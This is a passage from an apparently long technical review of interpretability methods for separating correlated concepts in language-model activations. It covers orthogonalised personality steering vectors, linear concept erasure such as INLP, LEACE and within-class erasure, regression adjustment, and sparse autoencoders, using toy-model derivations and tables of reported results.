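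This shows that orthogonalisation can isolate a concept well enough to be useful. The case was favourable, though, because a timestamp and a box are different objects in different parts of an image. A statement's economic and social attitudes may share words, tone and an implied speaker, so there is less reason to expect their directions in a network to be perpendicular.

### Personality vectors that stay coupled

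The Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) are a harder test. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) learned a vector for each trait from 5,000 texts high in it and 5,000 low in it. They took the difference between the two groups' mean activations at each layer, gave more weight to layers that separated the groups well, and projected the results onto a subspace that all five traits share.

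Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, then compared six treatments of such vectors in Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B.

| Treatment | What it removes | Largest remaining cosine in Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | not reported |
| Soft whitening | Overlap between all traits, meant to be partial | about 0 |
| Gram–Schmidt | All overlap, one vector at a time | about 0 |
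| Selective | The projection, only for pairs with a cosine beyond ±0.5 | 0.47 |
| Soft projection | Half of the projection for those pairs | 0.53 |
| Löwdin | All overlap, treating the traits equally | about 0 |

Soft whitening left no overlap, so in practice it was probably the same as Löwdin.

The researchers steered each trait up and down and had GPT-4o-mini rate the model's interview answers on all five traits, from 1 to 5. The next table gives the absolute difference between the ratings under upward and downward steering. In each cell, the first number is the effect on the intended trait and the second is the largest effect on any other trait.

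| Steered trait | Llama, original | Llama, Löwdin | Ministral, original | Ministral, Löwdin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 / 3.5 | 2.9 / 3.0 | 3.3 / 3.3 | 3.1 / 2.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 / 2.9 | 2.9 / 2.6 | 2.2 / 2.0 | 2.4 / 2.0 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 / 3.1 | 3.0 / 2.5 | 3.1 / 3.3 | 3.3 / 3.0 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 / 2.8 | 3.7 / 3.1 | 2.7 / 3.3 | 2.8 / 2.3 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 / 3.1 | 3.2 / 3.1 | 0.7 / 1.2 | 0.1 / 1.1 |

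Löwdin orthogonalization reduced the largest side effect, averaged over the five traits, from 3.1 to 2.9 in Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Ministral. Even with perpendicular vectors, steering one trait usually changed another trait almost as much as the intended one.

Gram–Schmidt did worse in Llama, where the vectors for conscientiousness and extraversion steered the model the wrong way, with effects of −3.0 and −3.1. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the order of the subtractions, but the software is a more likely cause. True Gram–Schmidt cannot reverse a vector, because what remains after subtracting a projection never points away from the original. They used QR decomposition, a standard routine that can return a vector with its sign flipped, and their measure of how much of each vector survived went as low as −1.00, which suggests an exact reversal.

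Reported fluency also fell. For openness, it dropped from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering up and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when steering down. The 5.0 and 3.8 figures come from the earlier study, not from a new run with the original vectors, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the drop.

Several things could keep the traits coupled. Steering in almost any desirable direction raised the other desirable traits and lowered neuroticism, so the model may associate desirable traits and low neuroticism with one kind of person. The judge may make the same association when it rates an answer. The steering was also strong, with many differences above 3 out of a maximum of 4. Near the ends of the scale, a moderate reduction in a side effect would be hard to see.

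Removing the overlap also left side effects in other experiments. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) subtracted the direction of an untargeted behaviour from a steering vector at every layer. The new vector still produced the intended behaviour, but it could also produce the untargeted one, at rates of up to 60% to 80% in three test cases. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports cross-talk between vectors that were nearly orthogonal, with a largest cosine of 0.086. Later layers can link two behaviours even when their steering vectors don't overlap.

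### Overlapping vectors that steer mostly on target

Directions for different traits can also overlap. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, learned vectors for both ends of each Big Five trait by prompting a model to show or suppress the trait while answering the same questions. They describe the vectors as approximately orthogonal, but some cosines were far from zero: 0.75 between "calm" and "dependable", 0.64 between "outgoing" and "careless", and −0.71 between "calm" and "careless".

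They tested one such pair directly in Qwen2.5-7B. The vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a cosine of 0.60. Adding only the "nervous" vector had these effects, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Strength | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 18.2 |

The side effect was 24% of the intended effect at strength 1 and 18% at strength 2, much less than one might expect from the cosine. The carelessness score could easily have risen further, since the "careless" vector raised it to 83.8 at strength 1.

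The side effects were also predictable. At strength 1, the "inventive" vector raised carelessness by 0.7 points and the "nervous" vector raised it by 7.7. Adding both raised it by 8.4, the sum of the two. In another test, Feng and colleagues held the "outgoing" vector at strength 1 and increased the "compassionate" vector from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1.

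These results do not directly contradict those of Bhandari and colleagues, who measured every trait and reported the largest side effect. Feng and colleagues tested only a few pairs, so other traits may have moved more. The two studies also built their vectors from different kinds of examples. But the "nervous" vector shows that a researcher can sometimes leave an overlap alone and measure the side effect instead. Orthogonalising that vector would have corrected a fairly small problem and risked making the model unusually careful.

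### Steering several traits at once

Orthogonality may be more useful when a researcher wants to control several traits together. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, point out that a probe trained on ordinary activations may fail once another vector has shifted them. Their method, *sequential adaptive steering*, trains the probes one after another, each on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations that the earlier vectors have shifted by random amounts. Since the shifts carry no information about the new trait, the probe learns to ignore them.

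The researchers tried to make Llama-3-8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable. Trait scores run from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is according to a language model, so a large rise suggests the text is becoming incoherent.

| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Separately trained vectors | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
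| Sequential training | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Sequential training, random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

When applied at well-chosen layers, the sequential vectors moved all three traits further and damaged the text much less. The cosines between the vectors also fell. The target profile is a demanding test because in Llama the original extraversion vector of Bhandari and colleagues strongly reduced neuroticism. But the comparison covers only the three steered traits and answers of at most 20 tokens, so it shows that the model can take on an unusual combination of traits but not that any one vector changes only one trait.

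Sequential training has the same weakness as Gram–Schmidt. If the first vector is confounded, the second becomes confounded in the opposite direction. In the toy model, at a single layer, large random shifts along a = u + 0.8v make the social probe insensitive to that direction, so the probe approaches v − 0.8u, the perpendicular vector that Gram–Schmidt would produce.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, change the coordinates instead of the vectors. They write an activation as

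h = z₁a + z₂b + remainder

and set z₁ and z₂ to values typical of a high or low level of each trait. Changing z₁ leaves z₂ the same even if a and b overlap. The model still moves along the original vector a, so the method cannot purify a confounded vector. But if a and b are the true directions, it reads and steers correctly: it measures each trait along a direction perpendicular to the other vector and steers along the trait's own.

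They tested this in Llama 2 7B Chat on pairs of traits such as seeking power and coordinating with other AIs, whose vectors had a cosine of 0.87. For each pair, they measured how much the score for one trait varied as they changed the strength of the other. Across the pairs with cosines of 0.62 to 0.87, this variation fell from 1.51 with ordinary vector addition to 0.83 with their method. The variation in wealth-seeking also fell, from 0.57 to 0.22, when the second trait was myopia (a preference for short-term rewards), although those two vectors were already almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.03. Much of the improvement must therefore come from something other than orthogonalisation, most likely from setting each trait to a fixed level instead of adding a fixed amount. Setting levels without the new coordinates gave a variation of 0.98 for the trait steered first and 0.36 for the trait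 steered second, whereas with the new coordinates the order made no difference.

Warmth and sycophancy remain hard to separate in their example of a therapist who is warm without being sycophantic. Without steering, the model chose the sycophantic answer in 85% of cases and the warm answer in 61.5%. Steering against sycophancy alone reduced these to 46% and 26.5%. Adding the warmth vector in the usual way brought warmth back to only 30%, and the new method brought it to 43%, with sycophancy at 51.5% in both cases. Ogasawara and colleagues found hardly any training examples that were warm but not sycophantic, which is the empty-cell problem again, and changing coordinates does not add any.

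### When orthogonalising is justified

Gram–Schmidt is justified for reading when the researcher has a clean direction for the nuisance concept. Suppose the economic vector is u + 0.8v, and the social vector is exactly v because it comes from statements that all take the same economic position. Subtracting the economic vector's projection onto v then gives u. Löwdin does worse because it also rotates the clean vector, which leaves the economic direction with a response of 0.35 to social attitude.

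Löwdin orthogonalization, or a penalty on overlap, makes more sense when both vectors come from the same correlated examples, the two concepts have similar strength, and there is independent reason to think the model represents them separately. Separate representation is plausible for beaks and tails but doubtful for economic and social attitudes, because changing one in a language model often changes the other.

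If the overlap exists in the model, removing it before steering can push the second attitude the opposite way. When vectors from balanced examples still overlap, it is safer to steer with the original vector and measure the side effects.

In each case, the researcher should also check the score's AUROC for predicting the nuisance among examples with the same target label. Klein measures how far this AUROC is from 0.5 in either direction to detect overcorrection as well, so u + 0.8v and u − 0.8v would both fail.

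The same check can show how much to subtract. In the toy model, Gram–Schmidt subtracts 0.98b from a, which is too much. Subtracting 0.8b gives

a − 0.8b = (u + 0.8v) − (0.8v + 0.64u) = 0.36u

This is the true economic direction, and its cosine with b is 0.62, so the two are not perpendicular. A researcher with a small balanced set could try different amounts and keep the one at which the score no longer changes with social attitude. Choosing this one number should take far fewer mixed cases than learning a new direction with thousands of entries.

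## Can the second concept be erased or held constant?

Subtracting 0.8b from a gave the true economic direction because 0.8 was exactly the right amount. Two kinds of methods estimate this correction from the labels. Erasure removes the nuisance concept from the activations before the researcher learns the target direction. Adjustment leaves the activations unchanged and estimates the effects of both labels together, each with the other held constant. Both methods need an economic and a social label for every statement, but the examples don't have to be balanced.

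### Projecting until a probe fails

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) in *Null It Out* (2020), to stop linear classifiers from reading protected attributes. To erase social attitude, a researcher would:

1. Train a linear probe to predict social attitude, and take its weights w.
2. Remove the part of every activation that lies along w, by replacing h with h − (h·w / w·w) w.
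3. Train a new probe on the result, and repeat until the probes do little better than guessing.

One round is rarely enough, because several directions can each partly predict the same label. With correlated labels, one of those directions may encode the target concept. Suppose the labels in the toy model agree 90% of the time and there is little noise. The first probe is then close to v, the true social direction, and removing v leaves only the economic part, Tu. But economic attitude still predicts the social label with 90% accuracy, so the second probe finds u, and the second projection removes u too.

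Kumar and colleagues proved that the damage can start in the first round. As in the earlier example with four statements, a probe for one concept can use the other even when this does not improve its accuracy. Suppose each activation consists of an economic and a social number, and the social probe has learned the direction (1, 1), an equal blend of the two. The statement (1, 3) is left-wing on both, but projecting out that direction turns it into (−1, 1). A classifier that uses only the economic number now classifies it as right-wing. The statement (1, −1), which had the same economic number, does not change. The economic classifier's output therefore now depends on social attitude, and later projections cannot undo this.

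Kumar and colleagues tested removal methods on real text, starting with clean classifiers, which did not use the nuisance. A sound method should leave such a classifier unchanged. One classifier detected whether a sentence contradicted another, with negation words as the nuisance. Repeated projection eventually reduced it to random guessing at every level of agreement between the two labels above 50%. Two tweet classifiers, with the author's gender or race as the nuisance, fell below 60% accuracy.

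Stopping early did not solve the problem. On artificial texts with 80% agreement, by the time the classifier's accuracy began to drop, it depended more on the nuisance than it had before the removal. Adversarial training, in which a network is trained both to do its task and to make a probe for the nuisance fail, also made clean classifiers use the nuisance. Interpretability researchers commonly take a loss of accuracy after a concept is removed as evidence that the model used the concept. These results undermine that test, because the clean classifiers lost accuracy even though they had not used the nuisance before the removal.

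### Making the averages equal

In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues erased concepts without searching for probes. They proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. For a yes/no label, removing the difference between the two averages is enough. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues had already tried this in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022). A single projection made gender about as hard for linear classifiers to detect as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

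LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible edit. Let μ be the average activation, Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, and s the covariance between the activations and the nuisance label. For a yes/no label, the formula simplifies to

h′ = h − s · [sᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / (sᵀΣ⁻¹s)

The linear regression prediction of the nuisance is sᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ), apart from scaling. LEACE moves each activation along s until this prediction is the same for every example. Of all linear edits that equalise the averages, LEACE changes the activations least in mean squared distance.

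Belrose and colleagues erased gender from a language model's representations of short biographies. A classifier's accuracy at predicting each person's profession from 28 options fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often it identified their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the erased representations. The erasure makes average activations equal for men and women, which does not guarantee that a classifier will be equally accurate for both within each profession.

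### Why erasing the nuisance also removes part of the target

In the toy model, the covariance between the activations and the social label points along v + ru, like the difference of means. Erasing this direction removes some economic attitude too. Consider any linear score h·w that a probe can still compute afterwards. Its average must be the same for socially left and socially right statements, so

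w·v + r (w·u) = 0, and therefore w·v = −r (w·u)

Every economic score that remains after the erasure responds to social attitude in the wrong direction, by a fraction r. At r = 0.8, this is the same overcorrection that Gram–Schmidt produced. With σ² = 0.01, the AUROC for economic attitude falls from almost 1 to 0.89. LEACE would also fail the test of Kumar and colleagues here, because a score that depended only on u before the erasure would respond to social attitude afterward.

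In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) tried to reduce the loss of information about the target label. Their method, SPLICE, removes the covariance between the activations and the nuisance label, as LEACE does, but leaves the covariance between the activations and the target label unchanged. They proved that a new linear classifier trained without a penalty on large weights makes the same predictions after either method, because both erase the same direction.

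The choice of erasure method matters when the classifier is trained with a penalty or stays frozen. With a penalty, classifiers were more accurate after SPLICE than after LEACE on biographies and toxic comments as the correlation between labels grew. Holstege and colleagues also tested frozen Llama models on prompts such as "the plumber wanted that", measuring the odds that the next word was "he" rather than "she". They tried to remove the effect of stereotypes (plumbers are men) while keeping the effect of factual gender (a waitress is a woman). The table shows how much a one-unit rise in the stereotype or factual-gender score multiplied the odds, so 1 means no effect.

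| Model | Erasure | Stereotype | Factual gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 7B | SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B | SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

SPLICE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE. Although it preserved the covariance, it still changed the models' behaviour, increasing the factual effect by half in one model and reducing it by almost a third in the other. SPLICE also equalises the averages, so it does not prevent the overcorrection in the toy model.

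### Erasing within each class

The researcher can avoid this problem by estimating the social direction with economic attitude held fixed. As with balanced examples, comparing socially left and socially right statements within one economic group gives v. Projecting out v leaves Tu plus noise, so the difference of means for the economic label is u.

Klein's nuisance-erased probes use these within-class differences. The erasure lowered the probes' response to the nuisance but did not eliminate it. Sampling error can explain some of the remaining response. In the toy model with 2,000 statements, 90% agreement, 4,096 dimensions and σ² = 0.01, the estimate of v has a cosine of only 0.90 with the true direction. Projecting out this estimate reduces the economic direction's response to social attitude from 0.80 to about 0.15.

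Within-class erasure cannot also equalise the overall averages when the labels are correlated, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. In the toy model, equal averages overall require w·v = −r (w·u), whereas equal averages within each economic class require w·v = 0. Both can hold only if r = 0 or the score has lost its economic content.

He and colleagues changed LEACE to remove the nuisance covariance within each target class. They tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays. The target was a collapsed lung, and the nuisance was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The table gives AUROC on new patients.

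| Test | No erasure | LEACE | Within-class LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube among images with the same diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube among images with the same diagnosis, better of the linear probe and the network | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Treated collapsed lungs were easier to detect than untreated ones before ordinary LEACE and harder to detect afterward, which is the overcorrection the toy model predicts. The within-class version kept most of the linear probe's accuracy and hid the tube about as well as ordinary LEACE did.

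The advantage of within-class erasure over LEACE depends on a strong association between the labels. Across 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, within-class erasure clearly helped only in the third of pairs with the strongest associations, and it did slightly worse than LEACE in the third with the weakest. The planned test of its average benefit was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

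### Does the erasure hold on new examples?

The guarantees apply to the data used to fit the eraser. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) therefore uses separate data to find each concept's directions, train the probes and test them. It compares five methods on the same kind of biographies, with profession and gender as the two concepts. In the next table, the first column of results uses only the profession directions, and the other two use what remains after those directions are removed.

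| Method | Profession accuracy, directions only | Profession accuracy after removal | Gender error after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 77.7% | 63.8% | 0.8% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 76.0% | 63.0% | 0.8% |
| Principal components of class averages | 72.2% | 29.8% | 14.8% |
| Covariance with the labels | 72.0% | 30.0% | 15.2% |
| LEACE | 76.0% | 30.0% | 15.1% |

The full activations predicted profession with 74.7% accuracy, compared with 30% for always guessing the most common profession, and gender with an error of 0.9%. The logistic regression directions were sufficient to predict profession, but so was much of the activation space outside them. A direction can therefore predict a concept well without being the only place where the model represents it. The three methods that removed profession also made gender much harder to predict. Correlated labels could cause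 this, as in the toy model, but so could overlap between the two concepts in the language model. The experiment did not vary the label correlation, so it does not show which.

LEACE removed much less speaker information in a speech model when tested on speakers it had not been fitted on. After Naowarat and colleagues fitted it on 40 speakers, a probe could still identify 40 other speakers with 54% accuracy. When they fitted and tested LEACE on the same speakers, accuracy fell to 2.7%, the same as always guessing the most common speaker. An eraser for social attitude fitted only on statements about abortion might likewise miss social attitudes to immigration.

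### Estimating both effects together

Adjustment predicts the activations from the labels instead of changing them:

h = b₀ + T b_T + N b_N + error

Least squares chooses the vectors b_T and b_N. In the toy model, given enough data, they satisfy

b_T + r b_N = u + rv

b_N + r b_T = v + ru

Subtracting r times the second line from the first gives (1 − r²) b_T = (1 − r²) u, so b_T equals u. In the same way, b_N equals v. The right-hand sides of the two original lines are the differences of means, a and b, so the regression computes b_T as (a − rb) / (1 − r²). This is the correction from the previous section, with the amount to subtract taken from the labels. It recovers u and v even if they overlap in the model.

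The regression has to include both labels. If the researcher regresses the activations on the social label alone, the estimated effect is v + ru, and subtracting it again removes some economic attitude. He and colleagues tested an earlier correction of this kind on the chest X-rays. It made tubes easier for a neural network to detect among images with the same diagnosis, raising AUROC by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with no correction.

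Adjusting for the second label makes the estimated direction noisier. When the labels usually agree, few examples can be used to separate the effects of the two attitudes, and the variance of each estimated entry grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the labels.

| Labels agree | r | Variance multiplied by | Uncorrelated statements worth as much as 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
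| 50% | 0 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 1.2 | 840 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.8 | 360 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 25 | 40 |
| 100% | 1 | no unique solution | 0 |

The 360 matches the effective sample size for reweighting in the earlier example. Regression uses all the statements and does not require the researcher to choose weights, but it is still limited by the shortage of mixed cases.

The better method depends on what the direction is for. The next table uses the toy model with enough data that sampling error is negligible. Each cell gives the same two measures as the table for Gram–Schmidt and Löwdin, with reading first and steering second. Overall erasure here means projecting out the difference between the two social averages. Both erasure methods then take the difference of means for the economic label.

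| Method | Labels only (r = 0.8, c = 0) | Model only (r = 0, c = 0.6) | Both (r = 0.8, c = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall erasure | −0.80 / −0.80 | 0 / −0.60 | −0.80 / −0.95 |
| Within-class erasure | 0 / 0 | 0 / −0.60 | 0 / −0.60 |
| Regression on both labels | 0 / 0 | 0.60 / 0 | 0.60 / 0 |

If the model's own directions for economic and social attitudes overlap, no single vector can both measure and steer economic attitude without involving social attitude. Within-class erasure gives the better vector for measuring, and regression gives the better one for steering.

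### Comparing how much each concept contributes

Shen and colleagues used a larger version of this regression, which they call an encoding probe, to separate grammar from vocabulary. They measure the contribution of a group of features by how much the unexplained share of variance rises when they leave that group out.

An encoding probe can give different results from ordinary probes. In one speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, after adjusting for unequal class sizes. But leaving out the phonetic features hurt the encoding probe's predictions more than leaving out the speaker's identity did. An attribute can therefore be easy to decode but account for little of the activation. For political statements, an encoding probe could use economic attitude, social attitude, topic, source and length as predictors.

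When two labels are correlated, one can appear to contribute little even though the model represents it as strongly as it would if they were uncorrelated. In the toy model, economic attitude accounts for a variance of 0.25, but at r = 0.8 the social label already predicts all but 0.09 of this. Shen and colleagues also caution that a group's contribution depends on how many numbers describe it and how detailed those numbers are.

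### Errors in the labels and effects that do not add up

Both families depend on correct labels, but different labeling errors bias each one. Suppose r = 0.8 and a random 10% of the social labels are wrong. Regression then gives u + 0.49v as the economic direction, because a faulty social label only partly holds social attitude constant. Within-class erasure still recovers v, though with more noise. If 10% of the economic labels are wrong instead, regression still recovers u, but the within-class social direction becomes v + 0.49u, and erasing it gives the economic score a coefficient of −0.49 on social attitude. A researcher could relabel a sample of statements by hand to see which error is more common.

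The regression also assumes that the economic and social effects are additive. If being economically left changes the activation differently for socially left and socially right statements, b_T is an average of the two changes and may describe neither group well. Adding the product T × N as a third predictor would show this difference if all four combinations of labels have enough examples.

Finally, these methods deal only with linear information. After LEACE, linear probes on new celebrity photographs could barely detect the erased attribute, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.55 across the four image models that He and colleagues tested, but small neural networks still reached 0.86 to 0.90. Linear erasure can be enough for a researcher who measures economic attitude with a linear score, but the later layers of a language model are nonlinear and may still recover the social attitude.

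## Do sparse autoencoders separate correlated concepts, and can each then be steered alone?

Every method described so far starts from labels, so the correlation between the labels can end up in the resulting direction. A *sparse autoencoder* learns directions without labels. If it learned separate directions for economic and social attitudes, a researcher could pick out the economic one and perhaps steer it alone.

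### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few active parts. Its *encoder* turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers z, called *latents*, and its *decoder* turns z back into an approximation ĥ:

z = ReLU(W_enc (h − b) + c)

ĥ = W_dec z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b and c are learned offsets. Each latent has its own direction in activation space, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to how active the latents are. One autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 latents for activations with 4,096 entries. Training minimises

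loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second, the *sparsity penalty*, keeps most latents at zero. Top-K autoencoders instead keep only the k largest latents for each activation.

In the toy model, two latents with the directions u and v can reconstruct every statement. Latents with the directions u + v, u − v and v − u can too, but a statement that is left-wing only on economics then needs either its own latent or a mixture of several. If concepts occur in many combinations and only a few are present at a time, one latent per concept is often the most efficient code. Training can therefore favour separate latents even for concepts that nobody has labelled. This depends on how often the concepts occur apart, so their correlation in the text still matters.

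### Why correlated concepts merge or split

When an autoencoder has too few latents, correlated concepts merge. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, attribute this to the reconstruction term in the training loss. Suppose the two labels in the toy model agree in 90% of statements, one latent fires exactly on the economically left ones, and no latent is available for social attitude. If the latent's direction is u, the autoencoder's best guess for the social part is a constant, which leaves an average squared error of 0.25 (ignoring noise). With the direction u + 0.8v, the error falls to 0.09. This direction is again the difference of means, although the autoencoder was trained without labels.

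Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a single latent on two artificial features. When the features were independent, the latent learned one of them correctly. When the second feature appeared in 20% of examples with the first and 10% of those without it, a correlation of only about 0.13, the latent also picked up some of the second feature. A strong sparsity penalty prevented this. When the correlation was negative, the latent picked up the second feature with a minus sign, and the penalty did not help. With one latent for each feature, the autoencoder learned both correctly despite the correlation.

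To look for the same problem in Gemma-2-2B, they added 64 latents to trained autoencoders, continued training, and measured how much the old latents' directions changed along the new ones. If an old latent's direction had included part of a missing latent's direction, further training should remove that part once the missing latent is added. The effect shrank as they increased the number of latents from 128 to 65,536, but it never disappeared.

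Even with enough latents, a sparse autoencoder can mix correlated features if too few latents can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained autoencoders on five artificial features, of which two were active on average. An autoencoder that also used two latents on average recovered all five features, but one limited to 1.8 mixed the correlated ones, even though it started from the correct solution. In a larger test with 50 features, the mixed solution had a reconstruction error of 2.73, against 4.88 for the correct directions under the same limit, so choosing the autoencoder with the lower error would mean choosing the wrong one. Allowing too many active latents also caused mixing, but left many latents correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most autoencoders in common use allow too few active latents.

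They suggest choosing the number of active latents that makes the decoder directions most nearly perpendicular. This method found the right number in their artificial data, and in Gemma-2-2B its choice agreed with the number at which small probes on the latents worked best. But the features in the artificial data were perpendicular to begin with. If the model's directions for economic and social attitudes are not perpendicular, the correct decoder directions for them should not be either.

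Extra latents cause the opposite problem by letting the autoencoder split a concept. In the toy model with 90% agreement, separate economic and social latents need an average of one active latent per statement. Adding a third latent for "left on both" reduces this average to 0.55, with equally good reconstruction. The economic latent then fires only on the tenth of economically left statements that are socially right. Chanin and colleagues describe a related problem, *feature absorption*, in which a latent for US cities fails to fire on New York and Detroit because more specific latents fire instead. Widening an autoencoder reduces merging but worsens absorption.

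### Finding known concepts in generated sentences

In real text, nobody knows which latents an autoencoder ought to find. Mueller and colleagues therefore generated sentences from a grammar, so that they knew the values of four concepts in each one: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and science. They had 382,459 training sentences and repeated suitable ones to control how often two values, usually positive sentiment and science, occurred together. The 1,007 test sentences had no built-in correlations.

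They compared logistic probes with four kinds of autoencoder in two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The autoencoders were ReLU, Top-K, SpADE, which can also capture concepts that a straight boundary cannot separate, and the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from the difference between two sentences' activations instead of single activations. For each concept value, they took the latent whose activity correlated most strongly with the label in training, then measured that correlation again on the test sentences.

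Probes did best by a wide margin until the training correlation reached 0.9, but their scores and SpADE's began to fall once it passed about 0.5. Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods for researchers who already know which concept they are looking for, such as economic attitudes.

The shift autoencoders scored about the same at every correlation, even 1. Joshi and colleagues, who introduced them, had already proved that under certain assumptions a sparse code for changes can recover the underlying concepts, which is not true of ordinary autoencoders. Part of the advantage is that differences between statements contain more examples of one concept changing alone. In the toy model at 90% agreement, only 10% of statements are mixed, but when two randomly drawn statements have different economic labels, their social labels are the same 18% of the time.

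This cannot explain the result at a correlation of 1, where positive sentiment and science always change together, so the data alone cannot separate them. A latent that blended the two equally would still correlate at about 0.7 with each label on the balanced test sentences, so a steady score may not mean that each latent represented only one concept. The shift autoencoders also used the model's final layer, whereas the others used a middle layer.

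### One concept, about ten latents

Mueller and colleagues then asked whether each latent tracks one concept and whether each concept has one latent. They trained classifiers to predict the concepts from the latents and recorded how important each latent was for each concept. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of a latent's importance that go to the four concepts, its *disentanglement* is

D = 1 + Σ pᵢ log₄ pᵢ

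A latent that matters for only one concept has D = 1, and one that matters equally for all four has D = 0. A latent with 90% of its importance for sentiment and 10% for domain has D = 0.77.

Disentanglement was high for all the autoencoders, meaning most latents were useful for only one concept. The reverse measure, *completeness*, was low because each concept was spread over many latents. Adding latents to a probe generally helped little after about ten, but with ReLU autoencoders the probe was still improving at 50.

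A researcher therefore has to choose a group of latents for each concept, and usually uses the labels to do so. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) scored each latent by the difference between its average activity in positive and negative examples, divided by its variance within the two classes. They amplified the latents with the highest scores, rebuilt the activations and learned a concept vector from the result. They tested the method in Llama-3.1-8B by measuring how much steering raised the share of 50 prompts that produced the intended kind of political speech. The method increased that gain from 20 to 36 percentage points for the difference of means and from 12 to 22 points for a probe.

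The method may remove noise but would not remove a confound. Suppose an autoencoder had found perfect economic and social latents. With a label correlation of 0.8, the social latent's average activity would differ between economically left and right statements by 0.8 of its full range. It would therefore rank high on the list, and because Zhao and colleagues amplified at least 50 latents, it would probably be among them. A better way to choose latents would be to compare economically left and right statements within each social group, as in within-class erasure. The main experiments did not measure whether steering changed any other concept.

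### Steering one latent at a time

Since most latents tracked only one concept, Mueller and colleagues expected that steering a latent would mostly affect that concept. For each concept value, they took the best latent and set it to five times its highest activity in the training data. They also added back whatever part of the activation the autoencoder had failed to rebuild, so that reconstruction errors could not affect the results. Probes on the model's final layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every concept value. Two scores summarise the changes:

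selectivity = effect of a latent on its own concept / sum of its effects on the other concepts

independence = effect of a concept's own latent on it / sum of the effects of other concepts' latents on it

All effects are absolute values. Both scores can exceed 1, and higher is better. The table gives the averages for training sentences with a weak and a strong correlation between positive sentiment and science.

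| Autoencoder | Correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

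On average, the side effects added up to more than the intended effect in every row. Because they are summed over many values, each side effect can be small even when the selectivity score is low. A latent for positive sentiment can disturb eight values of other concepts, so a selectivity of 0.5 means that the average side effect was a quarter of the intended effect. Some latents were much more selective than average, and the most selective shift latent in Pythia reached 1.29.

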